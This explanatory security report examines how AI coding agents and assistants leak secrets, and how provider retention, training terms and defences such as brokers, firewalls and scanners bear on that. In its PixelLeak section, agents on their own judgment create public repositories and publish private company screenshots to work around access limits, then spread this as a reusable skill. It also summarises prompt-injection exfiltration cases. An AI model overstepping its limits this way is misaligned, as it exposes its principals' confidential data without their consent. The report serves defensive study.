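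Even developers who know about security can expose secrets this way. On the blog ironPeak, someone who works in security describes approving commands after half a second's glance and later finding database passwords and API keys in the project's history. Developers use the approval prompt to decide whether a command is safe to run, and they can easily get that right while overlooking what happens to the command's text afterwards.

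Cherny also recommended auto mode. A commenter pointed out that auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command and save the answer. Cherny replied "good catch" and said the team was considering a check for secrets. A simple check might miss many of them, because two widely used secret scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, and a password such as `moon7` looks like an ordinary word.

By 10 November Anthropic had given no date for a fix. Users first reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed that report after 60 days without activity. Changing the model would not help, because Claude Code's ordinary code, rather than the model, writes the file, and Apiiro reproduced the behavior with several recent models. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code saved full commands to a project file by default, so Anthropic should be able to make Claude Code remember approvals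 more safely.

The same file has also leaked through npm. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Of those files, 33 contained working credentials, according to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* on bdtechtalks. That is about one in 13, a much higher proportion than Apiiro found on GitHub, though the two companies searched different collections with different methods.

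### Screenshots in a public repository

Claude Code's settings file leaked secrets through a fixed rule in the software. In another series of leaks, which the security company Glow named PixelLeak, agents themselves decided to publish private material. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories.

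The leaks began when developers asked agents to change how a program looked and attach screenshots to the pull request so that colleagues could compare the versions. A person can drop an image into the pull request page, and GitHub stores it and shows it to people with access. The agents worked from the command line, where they had no equivalent.

Glow reproduced the problem with a Minesweeper game in a private repository. It asked Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, to change the header color and provide screenshots. Glow then examined the agent's reasoning.

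The agent first considered storing the images in the private repository. It rejected this because GitHub's image proxy, Camo, fetches images without logging in, so reviewers would see only broken images. The agent also wanted the repository to contain only the game's single file, `index.html`. Camo is the same proxy that Mayraz used in CamoLeak.

It concluded that "the only way" to meet both requirements was to keep the screenshots somewhere else, so it created a new public repository, uploaded the two images and linked to them from the pull request. This let the reviewers see the screenshots, as the developer had asked, but also made them visible to the public.

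The agent had noticed that the repository was private, but it treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying images and did not consider that the owner might want the images to be private too. Instead of using a public repository, it could have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and asked the developer to attach them in the browser, which would have taken a few seconds.

No malicious text influenced the agent, so training it to resist prompt injection would not have prevented this. It needed to recognise that publishing is a serious step and ask first. Limiting its credentials would have worked without that judgement, because an agent whose token covers only one existing repository cannot create another.

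An agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published screenshots of an internal billing screen, including a utility company's records. The images were still online when Glow notified the manufacturer. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) also singles out the billing records. At a financial company, the screenshots showed an internal system for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Most of Glow's examples reveal customer data or unreleased products rather than passwords, but a screenshot can also show a readable key.

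In 93 percent of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. A company that checked only its official GitHub repositories would have missed them, and it might have no control over a former employee's account. Software that searches code for secrets reads text, so it would not normally detect a password in an image.

People had already built the same insecure method into gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Developers in about a third of the affected organizations were using it. At several large organizations, an agent had found gitshot by itself and used it to get around GitHub's limitation.

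At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and were applying it to every development task. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features weeks or months from release. A colleague might have objected if an employee had done this once, but the agents made the workaround routine before anyone stopped them.

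### Debug output in the model's context

Developers also publicly share skills, which are usually folders of written instructions and scripts for the agent to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 of the about 170,000 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and found that 520, or 3.1 percent, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the other 437 leaked credentials because their developers had made mistakes.

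The most common mistake was printing secrets in debug output, the messages a program prints to show its developer what it is doing. A developer whose login code fails might print the access token to check that it has arrived, then forget to remove that line. The token then appears briefly in the terminal of anyone who runs the script, and if an agent runs it, the token also enters the model's context. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's access and refresh tokens.

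This accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 leaks that Chen and colleagues attribute to mistakes, or 73 percent. The model doesn't need the token, even though the script may. For example, the script could use the token to fetch a document and pass only the document to the model. A forgotten print command would expose the token to the model as well.

To find these leaks, the researchers searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credential handling. They ran 3,156 candidates with Claude Code on isolated machines, using uniquely marked fake credentials so that they could trace any leak to its source. They tested each skill three times with a normal request and three times with malicious text in the material it processed. Three of the researchers then reviewed the suspicious results by hand.

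Of the 437 skills, 237 revealed a credential only after reading malicious text. The other 200, about 1.2 percent of the sample, leaked during normal requests. At that rate, roughly 2,000 skills across the marketplace would do the same.

Chen and colleagues also describe 89.6 percent of the 520 skills as exploitable "during normal execution", which is hard to reconcile with those 237. "Exploitable" is also too strong for some of the leaks. A token in the model's context is not yet public, and the person using the agent is often the token's owner. To steal it, someone else would have to access the session or inject instructions that make the agent send it out.

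A key written directly into a skill is immediately public. The researchers found such keys in 107 skills, and in 72 percent of these cases the commit messages mentioned an AI assistant such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. They suggest that assistants may be spreading the habit. But they don't say how many skills without such keys were also written with an assistant's help, and that proportion could be just as high among people who write skills for agents. After the developers removed their keys, copies remained in more than 50 forks.

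Debug output can also become public later, because some developers save session transcripts in the project's folder. Apiiro found secrets in such transcripts in public GitHub repositories, where a token that a script printed once could remain readable as long as the repository exists.

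## What the provider receives, keeps and may train on

When a script prints a token into an assistant's context, the token goes to the provider's servers with the rest of the prompt, and copies may remain there. How long they remain and whether a company may train a model on them depend on the customer's plan, the model and where the developer was using the assistant. GitHub changed several of these terms for Copilot during 2026.

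### Where a Copilot prompt goes

GitHub runs Copilot, but other companies supply most of the models and host many of them. According to GitHub's hosting page, as of July 2026, OpenAI's models ran on OpenAI's servers and on GitHub's part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's ran on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and Google hosted its own Gemini models. A model's developer does not always receive the code. GitHub and Microsoft host Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the United States and do not send prompts to Moonshot.

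The plan also affects who receives the code. Inline suggestions for Business and Enterprise customers come from models hosted on Azure, while those for Free and Student users come from models hosted by Fireworks AI, a separate company.

GitHub has zero data retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies do not store prompts or answers after handling a request. The Anthropic agreement does not cover some features still in testing. Amazon also promises not to store prompts. For Gemini, GitHub's page quotes a promise not to train on prompts but mentions no limit on how long Google may keep them.

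Anthropic's most capable models are a larger exception. When a Copilot user selects Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs to run software that detects harmful use, though it does not train on them. GitHub therefore leaves Fable 5.2 off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it, and treats enabling it as agreeing to the retention (GitHub, 2026). Individual subscribers on the Pro+ and Max plans have no administrator to make that decision.

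GitHub can approve some large customers to use the Fable models without retention until the end of 2026. After that, they will need a new Anthropic system that monitors use automatically and lets eligible customers hold the stored data and its encryption keys. Until then, most organizations cannot use the Fable models with zero retention.

Enterprises can also restrict where models process their code. In April, GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026) announced processing within the United States or the European Union, at first without Gemini models. GitHub promises in its documentation that code and prompts stay in the chosen region while a model processes them. This may satisfy a legal requirement about location, but it does not shorten how long anyone keeps the data.

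### How long GitHub keeps it

GitHub may keep its own copy even if the model's host keeps nothing. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), by a Microsoft employee, listed the retention periods for Business and Enterprise customers in November 2025. The table also includes a change that GitHub (2026) announced in August.

| Where the developer uses Copilot | How long GitHub keeps prompts and answers |
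|---|---|
| Chat and completions in a code editor | Not kept |
| Copilot CLI | 28 days |
| Chat on github.com and in the mobile app | 28 days; after the announced change, the life of the account |
| Copilot cloud agent | Session logs for the life of the account |

GitHub also keeps data about how people use Copilot, such as which suggestions they accept, for two years.

The contract may be less specific than this list. Under Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the terms for customers who buy Copilot through Microsoft, GitHub deletes prompts sent from the editor once it has generated the suggestions. It keeps prompts sent from the CLI and other tools outside the editor "to provide the service", but the terms don't specify for how many days.

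GitHub explained in a 2024 FAQ that chat on github.com, in the mobile app and in the CLI needs earlier messages to give good answers. Chat in the editor needs them too, but the editor can store the conversation on the developer's machine and send it again with each request. Rafael found such a local store in VS Code, so a conversation that GitHub does not keep may still exist on a developer's laptop.

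The August announcement matters most for secrets that developers paste into the chat on github.com. GitHub planned to merge this chat with the cloud agent no earlier than 28 September 2026 and apply the agent's existing data retention rule to it. GitHub would previously have deleted a password pasted into the chat on 1 March by the end of that month, but under the new rule it could keep the password for as long as the account exists. GitHub planned to turn the merged service on by default, and organizations that opt out lose Copilot on github.com and in the mobile app.

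### Training on individual users' code

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on individual users' Copilot data unless they opted out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) applies the change to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and excludes Business and Enterprise. GitHub added that the list of products might grow. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* also lists the newer Max plan among the plans where training is on by default.

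Besides the questions people type, the data includes the code shown to the model, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the repository, and the suggestions a user accepts or changes, according to GitHub's announcement. GitHub says it uses this data because real use improves the models. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

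GitHub may share the data with its affiliates, including Microsoft, and they may use it to develop their own AI. GitHub does not give the data to outside model companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to train their own models.

GitHub promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But when Copilot sends code from a private repository to a model, that code becomes an input, and GitHub may train on it. For example, if a developer on the Pro plan uses Copilot on 12 of a private repository's 200 files, GitHub may train on what Copilot sent from those 12 files but not on the other 188.

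This distinction protected more code when Copilot only completed lines. A coding agent may search the whole repository to fix one bug, and everything it reads becomes input. GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April, define input to include attachments, conversation history and "code in your workspace".

Users can opt out under "Privacy" in their Copilot settings. GitHub kept the preference of users who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement. heise online's *Only with opt-out* instead reports an exemption for users who had objected to public code matching, which is a different setting. Anyone relying on an old choice should therefore check the current privacy setting. *Only with opt-out* also reports that students and teachers with free Pro access are exempt.

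Opting out stops GitHub from collecting new data, but someone who opts out in December may already have contributed eight months of it. Users can ask GitHub to delete their personal data, though GitHub does not say how that would affect a model it has already trained.

For users in the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but gives people a right to object. The developer can find the setting to object, but a customer whose name and address appear in the developer's test data probably does not know that Copilot has received them.

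GitHub says it uses filters to remove sensitive data before training. The filters should catch many keys with a recognisable format, but ordinary passwords are harder to detect.

Anthropic had made a similar change for Claude Code about seven months earlier, in August 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asked people on personal plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The table compares the two products, using Anthropic's 2025 terms.

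| Product and plan | Training on prompts and code | How long the provider keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub's announcement gives no period for training data |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | From no retention to the life of the account, depending on where the developer uses it |
| Claude Code, personal plans | If the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
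| Claude Code, business plans | No, by default | 30 days as standard |

Both companies thus treat business customers better than individuals, and an employee who signs in with a personal account gets the individual terms.

### What a customer can check

Customers can verify only part of what a provider receives, keeps and may train on. Rafael's August 2026 traffic inspection found that Copilot sent recent edits from other files, which supports GitHub's broad description of what it collects. On an individual plan, such an edit would count as an input that GitHub may train on, even if the developer never asked Copilot about the file.

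Companies in regulated industries often inspect their network traffic this way, so they could repeat the test on their own version of Copilot. But traffic inspection shows only what leaves the machine, not whether GitHub deletes a prompt after 28 days or whether a model's host keeps a copy. For that, a customer has to rely on the contract and outside auditors.

### Content exclusion

Administrators can also try to keep particular files out of prompts with content exclusion, which is available only on the Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* lists the setting under "Copilot" in the repository's settings. Organization and enterprise owners can set exclusions too.

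According to GitHub's August 2026 documentation, Copilot does not make inline suggestions in an excluded file or use the file's contents in chat, code reviews or suggestions for other files. GitHub has extended exclusion to more features over time.

| Copilot feature | Honours content exclusion? |
|---|---|
| Inline suggestions and ordinary chat in supported editors | Yes |
| Code review on github.com | Yes |
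| Chat on github.com and in the mobile app | Yes, as a preview feature |
| Copilot CLI and the Copilot app | Yes, since 2 September 2026 |
| Edit and Agent modes in VS Code and other editors | No, as of August 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | No |

The most important recent addition is that content exclusions now cover the Copilot CLI, which still ignored them in April. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) says that Copilot won't use excluded files as context, but does not explain what happens when a test or another program reads an excluded file and prints its contents. An administrator should test this with a fake password before relying on the setting.

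The setting also doesn't stop Copilot from receiving information about an excluded file indirectly from the editor, such as the type of a value or the description that appears when a developer points at a name. This is usually harmless, but in TypeScript, a common programming language, the type of a fixed piece of text can be the text itself, so the editor could in principle pass on a password.

Exclusions also do not apply to symbolic links or to repositories on remote file systems. RoguePilot used a symbolic link to get Copilot to open a file outside its permitted folder, and an attacker or a careless developer could similarly link to an excluded file.

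Copilot's own software enforces file exclusions. The editor extension sends the repository's address to GitHub, receives the list of exclusions and follows it. The operating system still lets the developer's other programs, including other assistants such as Claude Code, read the excluded files. A repository administrator's exclusions apply to Copilot users in the same enterprise, so they may not cover a contractor who uses a personal Copilot plan.

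According to jorgebalderas, Copilot does not index files on Git's ignore list by default, but it may still use one that is open or that the developer mentions. Ignoring a `.env` file therefore does not fully protect it from Copilot, though many developers assume it does. Content exclusion is useful for confidential code that the assistant does not need, but it is a poor way to protect a live password, which would be safer outside the project folder.

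### Secrets memorised from public code

Before assistants could open files, researchers worried more about secrets in a model's training data. In *Do Not Give Away My Secrets* (2023), Yizhan Huang and colleagues tested whether Copilot would reproduce such secrets. They collected public code containing 18 kinds of credentials, removed each credential and asked Copilot to fill the gap. They obtained 2,702 strings in the correct format for a credential from 900 such prompts.

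Most of these keys were probably made up, because a model that has seen many keys can write a convincing new one. The published version of the study reports that at least 3.6 percent, or about 100, matched real strings in GitHub repositories. The researchers found two credentials that still worked. They did not test most of the others, because logging in with someone else's key would have been unethical. The owners had already published the credentials on GitHub, where a thief could have found them more easily by searching.

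The 2023 figures can't be taken as a leak rate for current assistants, because the models have changed completely since then and GitHub's FAQ describes filters that block hard-coded credentials in suggestions or warn the user about them. GitHub's bounty rules exclude strings "that resemble tokens", which makes sense if most are invented, but the rule also excludes any real ones.

GitHub has decided to train on individual users' data, which can include code that was never public. A private key in that code would leak to another user only if it got past GitHub's filters, the model memorised it, and that user got the model to output it. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a private key usually does not. Any one key is therefore unlikely to leak, but its owner would have no way to find out if it did.

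### Repositories that had once been public

Search engines also keep copies of code. In February 2025, the security company Lasso Security reported in *Wayback Copilot* that Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant separate from GitHub Copilot, could return code from GitHub repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

Lasso noticed the problem when the assistant returned code from one of Lasso's own private repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's Bing search engine had saved a copy. After Lasso made the repository private again, GitHub showed visitors an error page, but the assistant could still use Bing's copy.

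Lasso's researchers then listed repositories that had been public in 2024 but were no longer available, and looked for them in Bing's cache. They found more than 20,000, belonging to over 16,000 organizations and containing more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. Lasso did not report that anyone had stolen this data.

Lasso told Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. In December, Microsoft stopped showing people links to cached pages, but Lasso found that the assistant could still access them.

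Microsoft's rating is defensible, since the owners had published the code and anybody could have copied it while it was public. But the assistant made forgotten code much easier to find. A company that discovers a repository has been public, even for an hour, should replace every secret in it, because making the repository private again blocks new visitors but doesn't remove existing copies.

### What an organization has to decide

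Whether GitHub may train on a customer's data depends mostly on the plan. Business and Enterprise customers get a contractual promise that GitHub won't train on their data, along with content exclusion and control over which models their staff can use. Their contracts may differ. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, organizations that bought Copilot directly before 5 March 2026 are under older, now-archived terms, while those that buy through Microsoft are under Microsoft's terms.

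Some organizations may prefer to run a model on their own machines. Brethof AI found that VS Code's chat and agents could use one through Ollama, a program for running models locally, without a GitHub account. But the reviewer tested this with a cloud model accessed through Ollama, so the prompts would still have left the computer. An administrator has to check where the model runs as well as which program calls it.

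Companies have less control over personal accounts than over their own. GitHub excludes data from enterprise-owned repositories from training, even if the developer has an individual plan. This helps large customers, but it may not help a small firm without an enterprise account, and it would not help a company whose employee has copied its code into a personal repository. Glow found that most of the internal screenshots agents published were in employees' own accounts, so company material does end up in personal accounts.

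Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* requires staff to use a licence that the university manages. They can use a personal plan on the university's code only if they have turned off training and obtained written approval in advance. However, the university cannot easily check whether training is turned off in a personal account.

jorgebalderas recommends blocking Copilot Free with firewall rules, because not every editor has a way to turn it off. A firewall works on the company's network and on laptops that send all their traffic through that network. It will not stop someone from using Copilot Free on a copy of the code on their own computer at home.

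The organization also has to decide which repositories an assistant may open. *ChatGPT and large language models* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises against sending public models sensitive information or anything that would cause trouble if it became public. It also advises organizations to read a provider's terms before asking sensitive questions. This advice still holds, but it assumes that a person decides what to send. A coding agent makes many of those decisions itself, so the equivalent rule is to keep it out of repositories whose contents the organization would not send.

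In December 2025 the NCSC said in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should limit the damage it can do. A company choosing which repositories to open to an assistant therefore needs to consider attackers as well as the provider, because good retention terms do not protect code that an agent can publish by itself.

Code often contains personal data, such as customer records in a test file or email addresses in a log. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects an organization to have a contract with any company that processes personal data for it, and to carry out an impact assessment first if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. A Business or Enterprise agreement can provide this contract, but an employee's personal plan is between GitHub and the employee,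 so the employer has no contract covering its customers' records. Replacing real records with invented ones avoids most of this problem and seldom makes the tests worse.

GitHub's audit log records events such as changes to Copilot's settings and licences, but not the prompts that developers send from their own machines. If GitHub also keeps no prompts from the editor, a company may be unable to find out whether a particular password was sent. Short retention protects the data but also removes evidence of what was sent. A company that wants its own record of prompts has to create one, and that record would contain the same secrets and need the same protection.

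Owners of secrets that have entered a prompt should revoke and replace them, starting with those that open live systems. Asking the provider to delete the conversation first would waste time, because the old secrets work until someone revokes them. The owners should then check the logs of the systems those secrets open for unfamiliar use. After that, they can look for remaining copies, which may be in the chat history, the agent's session log, a transcript in the project folder or the editor's local database.

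A GITHUB_TOKEN from a finished job has already expired, so it doesn't need replacing. A production database password sent from an editor on a Business plan is unlikely to be stolen from GitHub, which should not have kept it, but replacing it is usually less work than finding out where else it went.

Unlike credentials, personal data such as a customer's medical record cannot be revoked after exposure. Under the ICO's rules, an organization has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Sending records to a provider under a suitable contract is not normally a breach in itself, but sending them through an employee's personal account may well be. The organization therefore needs to know which account the developer used before it can decide whether to report.

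## Defences, and which of these leaks each would have stopped

A provider's contract limits what the provider does with code, but it cannot stop an agent from sending a key to an outsider. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences rely on the model's judgement and address one threat at a time, and that the risk grows with the agent's authority. Limits on an agent's credentials and network connections are more dependable, because they still apply when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

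### Narrower tokens and a separate identity

The simplest such limit is a token that covers only one repository. GitHub enforces that limit on its own servers, so nothing an attacker writes in an issue can widen it. It would have stopped GitLost, and the Codex branch-name flaw would have exposed one project instead of all the victim's code. These conclusions rest on how the attacks worked, because nobody has measured how many thefts narrow tokens prevent.

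The drawback is mostly extra work, because someone with 30 projects has more tokens to create and renew. Some tasks also still need a broader token. GitHub is making the more convenient option, the OAuth tokens for GitHub CLI, a little safer. In October 2026 it began a public preview of tokens that expire and renew themselves, according to Griffiths (2026), a developer advocate at GitHub. Like other short-lived tokens, these help mainly against thieves who are slow to use them, and they don't reduce the number of repositories each token opens.

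An agent can also have its own identity, such as a GitHub App, instead of using the developer's. An administrator can then give it fewer permissions, find its actions in the logs, and switch it off without locking out the developer. Griffiths' newsletter also lists a new app permission for creating repositories. Withholding it would have stopped PixelLeak, and the agent could still have changed code. A separate identity does not prevent theft by itself. Copilot's cloud agent had its own permissions, and its tokens were still stolen in Comment and Control.

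### Keeping the secret away from the model

A broker is a program that holds a secret and uses it on an agent's behalf. To look up a GitHub account, for example, the agent sends a request without a token. The broker adds the token outside the agent's sandbox, forwards the request to GitHub and returns the answer. The token never enters the context, so the model cannot copy it into a web address or a test file.

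OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends brokers for credentials to outside services. It warns that keeping a secret in a secure store does not protect it if other software copies it into the agent's environment, where code written by the agent can read it. One key must stay in that environment to connect it to OpenAI, but OpenAI gives this key no other permissions.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of one broker, Corvic Security Vault, by its maker, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, the company's researchers ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, a US economic data service. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. They searched for credentials in environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of outgoing requests. They also contacted echo services, which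 send back whatever they receive, to check whether the broker had attached a credential to a request for the wrong server.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it held no token. None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and the echo services received no credential. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no internet connection would also have kept credentials from the echo services.

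The connection to FRED failed because Corvic's broker put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not have done its work. The researchers counted this as a functional fault, separate from the 16 security results. It illustrates a broker's main drawback, which is that somebody has to set it up correctly for each service.

These measurements come from a small, hand-picked set of probes. The researchers searched for known token formats and could have missed others. They did not test redirects, in which an approved server passes a request on to another address. They also did not attack a working agent with injected instructions, which they consider the most valuable next test.

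The researchers also scored eight threats with and without the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. With the broker, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with excessive permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements, but GitLost supports the scores of 12 and 15, because the agent in that case leaked a private file without holding a token.

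### A proposed hardware key for agents

A broker still stores tokens that would work for anyone who stole them. *Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November 2026, would replace these tokens where possible with keys that cannot leave a computer's security chip. It starts by identifying four classes of failure in five incidents. The last column of the table matches each class to a case.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | A case that fits |
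|---|---|---|
| F1, ambient bearer secrets | The agent and other programs can read a credential that works from any machine | The token in a Codespace, in RoguePilot |
| F2, in-agent controls | Safeguards run inside the program they are meant to restrain | Copilot CLI's check for read-only commands |
| F3, over-broad scope | A credential opens more than the task needs, or lasts longer | The Codex token that opened all of a user's repositories |
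| F4, missing attribution | A service cannot tell the agent's actions from the developer's | PixelLeak's screenshots in employees' own accounts |

The design adapts passkeys, the login keys that stay in a person's device and work only on the site that registered them. An agent would have a separate key for each service. When the agent connected, the service would send a random challenge. A program outside the agent would have the chip sign it, and the service would verify the signature. The software running the agent would supply the service's address, so injected text could not get a signature for the wrong site. A person would sign a list of permitted actions in advance and individually approve risky ones, such as publishing a package.

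The paper predicts that this would have blocked the Nx malware, the Shai-Hulud worm and Comment and Control, and contained the leak through GitHub's MCP server, though nobody has built the full system. The Nx prediction seems too optimistic because it assumes that no credentials remain on the disk. The malware also took .env files, which would still need to hold the password for any database that accepts only a password.

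Malware could also try to get the authenticator to sign on its behalf. The authenticator would reject requests from programs it did not recognise, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request. The design therefore relies on people to approve the riskiest actions, and the paper acknowledges that they may tire of doing so.

### Limiting where data can go

If an agent reads a secret, restricting its outgoing connections may still prevent a leak. In Adversa's test of Copilot CLI, the production secrets went to an unknown server. A sandbox that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked that transfer, whichever model Copilot was using.

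By default, the Copilot cloud agent's firewall allows access to GitHub's own services and a recommended list of sites that supply the software packages, container images and browser downloads an agent needs to build and test a project. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning can alert a maintainer to a failed attack.

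GitHub documents several gaps in the firewall. It doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps, it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, and sophisticated attacks may bypass it. Unless the organization prevents it, repository administrators can allow more addresses or turn the firewall off. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains, so an administrator who permits a hosting service may also permit an attacker's site there. Allowing only a specific web address and the pages below it is safer but takes more work to maintain.

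Stolen data can also leave through an approved site. Guan sent tokens out through GitHub, and Meged encoded secrets in Hugging Face's public download counts. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* restricts agentic workflows to a similar list of permitted domains and logs their traffic, but GitLost leaked data in a comment on GitHub, which these workflows must be able to reach.

OpenAI is stricter with Codex in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts can reach the internet, but the agent that runs after them cannot by default. Codex also removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These limits would not have stopped the malicious branch name, because its command ran during setup, before either limit applied.

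In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff run Codex. Administrators allow expected domains, require approval for unfamiliar ones and let Codex fetch web pages only from OpenAI's cache. Using the cache should prevent Codex from leaking a secret in a web address, because the request would not reach the attacker's server. Employees cannot override the administrators' requirements, whereas a Copilot CLI user can turn off permission checks with one option. OpenAI does not report how many attacks these controls have blocked.

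### A network identity for Codex Cloud

Network limits also matter inside a company. When OpenAI launched Codex Cloud in October 2026, it let customers connect the agent's machines to a private Tailscale network. By default, Codex could then reach nearly everything on that network, including internal services that outsiders cannot open.

Tailscale advised customers on 6 October to give these machines their own identity. Each machine joins the network with a key and would otherwise inherit the access of the person who created the key. If the administrator labels the key `tag:codex`, the network can apply separate rules to every machine that uses it, such as allowing access to a test server but not the payroll system. Tailscale also recommends setting an expiry date for the key and recording connections, though only its Premium and Enterprise plans include recording. According to Cursor's *Secrets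 & Network*, its cloud agents can use Tailscale too, so the same precautions make sense there.

This advice comes from a vendor, Tailscale, which reports no test of it. The rules limit only what Codex can reach inside the private network, so a company still needs separate limits on what Codex can send to the public internet.

Someone could also steal the key. OpenAI's instructions call for a reusable key so that each new machine can join, and a thief might use it to connect another machine. In a separate post, Tailscale describes an intrusion at Hugging Face in which an AI agent used a stolen Tailscale key. Tailscale says workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. A machine using federation proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives temporary access, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

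### What a scanner can recognise

Secret scanning searches code for credentials, and push protection blocks an upload that contains one. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, combines two common methods (Reed, 2026, in *OSS Spotlight*). It looks for known formats, such as the fixed letters at the start of an Amazon key, and for strings that look random. It measures randomness as Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string.

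The password `moon7` has about 1.9 bits of entropy per character, while a random 40-character key usually has nearly 5. A scanner that flags strings above 3.5 would catch the key and miss the password. A threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag ordinary programming words such as `print`, which scores 2.3. Developers would then get so many false alarms that they might ignore real leaks.

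Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) is the best evidence of how well push protection works. The company, which sells a scanner, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories from August 2025. In July 2026 it found 543,699 credentials that still worked. The snapshot contained only each repository's default branch, without its history, so the true number is probably higher.

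Push protection roughly halved the rate at which the credentials it recognises reached public code, but it did not recognise the format of 51.8 percent of the leaked credentials that still worked. Just under 200,000 of the total, about 37 percent, appeared after GitHub turned push protection on by default.

GitHub's October 2026 detection model is meant to find passwords without a fixed format. It reads the code around a string, so it can distinguish `moon7` in a database login from `moon7` as the name of a game level. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code*, reports that the model builds on ModernBERT, a language model. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report that "weighted acceptance" rose by 11.5 percent and the median scan time fell by 86 percent. These are GitHub's own figures, and neither measures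 how many passwords the model misses.

Existing customers with AI password alerts received the new model at no extra charge. Its use in push protection was still in private preview in October. This use matters more because it can stop a password before it enters the repository's history. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) says the model's push protection checks will use paid credits even when they block nothing, which could discourage busy projects from turning them on.

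Neither method works on screenshots, because an image file stores visible text as pixel colors rather than letters. A scanner would first have to convert the image to text, which takes more computing and can introduce errors. Even perfect conversion would not have stopped most of PixelLeak, because a customer's billing record does not look like a key.

### Checks inside Copilot

On 17 November 2026, GitHub added secret detection to Copilot's code reviews as a public preview. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes using fixed patterns for more than 500 types of secret and AI models for those without a recognisable format. An administrator has to turn the feature on. Copilot then uses review comments to flag any secrets it finds, so that the developer can remove them before merging.

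By the time a pull request is open, the developer has already uploaded the secret. On a public repository, strangers can read the pull request immediately, so removing the key before merging does not keep it private. It is better to check before uploading. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* that developers and agents can do this in Copilot CLI with the `/security-review` command. The command is off by default, uses paid credits and examines only current changes, so it will not find a key that someone committed last year.

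GitHub (2026) also lets agents scan for secrets through its MCP server, in repositories that have its Secret Protection product. This could catch a key that an agent has copied into a test by mistake, but injected instructions could make an agent skip the scan. Push protection does not depend on the agent, so a project should keep it on even if its agents run their own checks.

### Why a leaked secret has to be revoked

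A deleted file stays in the repository's history, so Gitleaks has a separate mode for searching old commits. Rewriting the history would not remove a secret from forks or downloaded copies, but revoking the secret makes every copy useless because the service stops accepting it.

GitHub can speed this up for some types of token. *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes a program that notifies the company that issued a token when the token is found in a public repository. The company may then revoke it. GitHub also sends a harmless request to the service to test whether a leaked credential still works. This helps owners decide which alerts to handle first. GitHub's engineers used Copilot to add almost 90 token types to the 32 they could already test.

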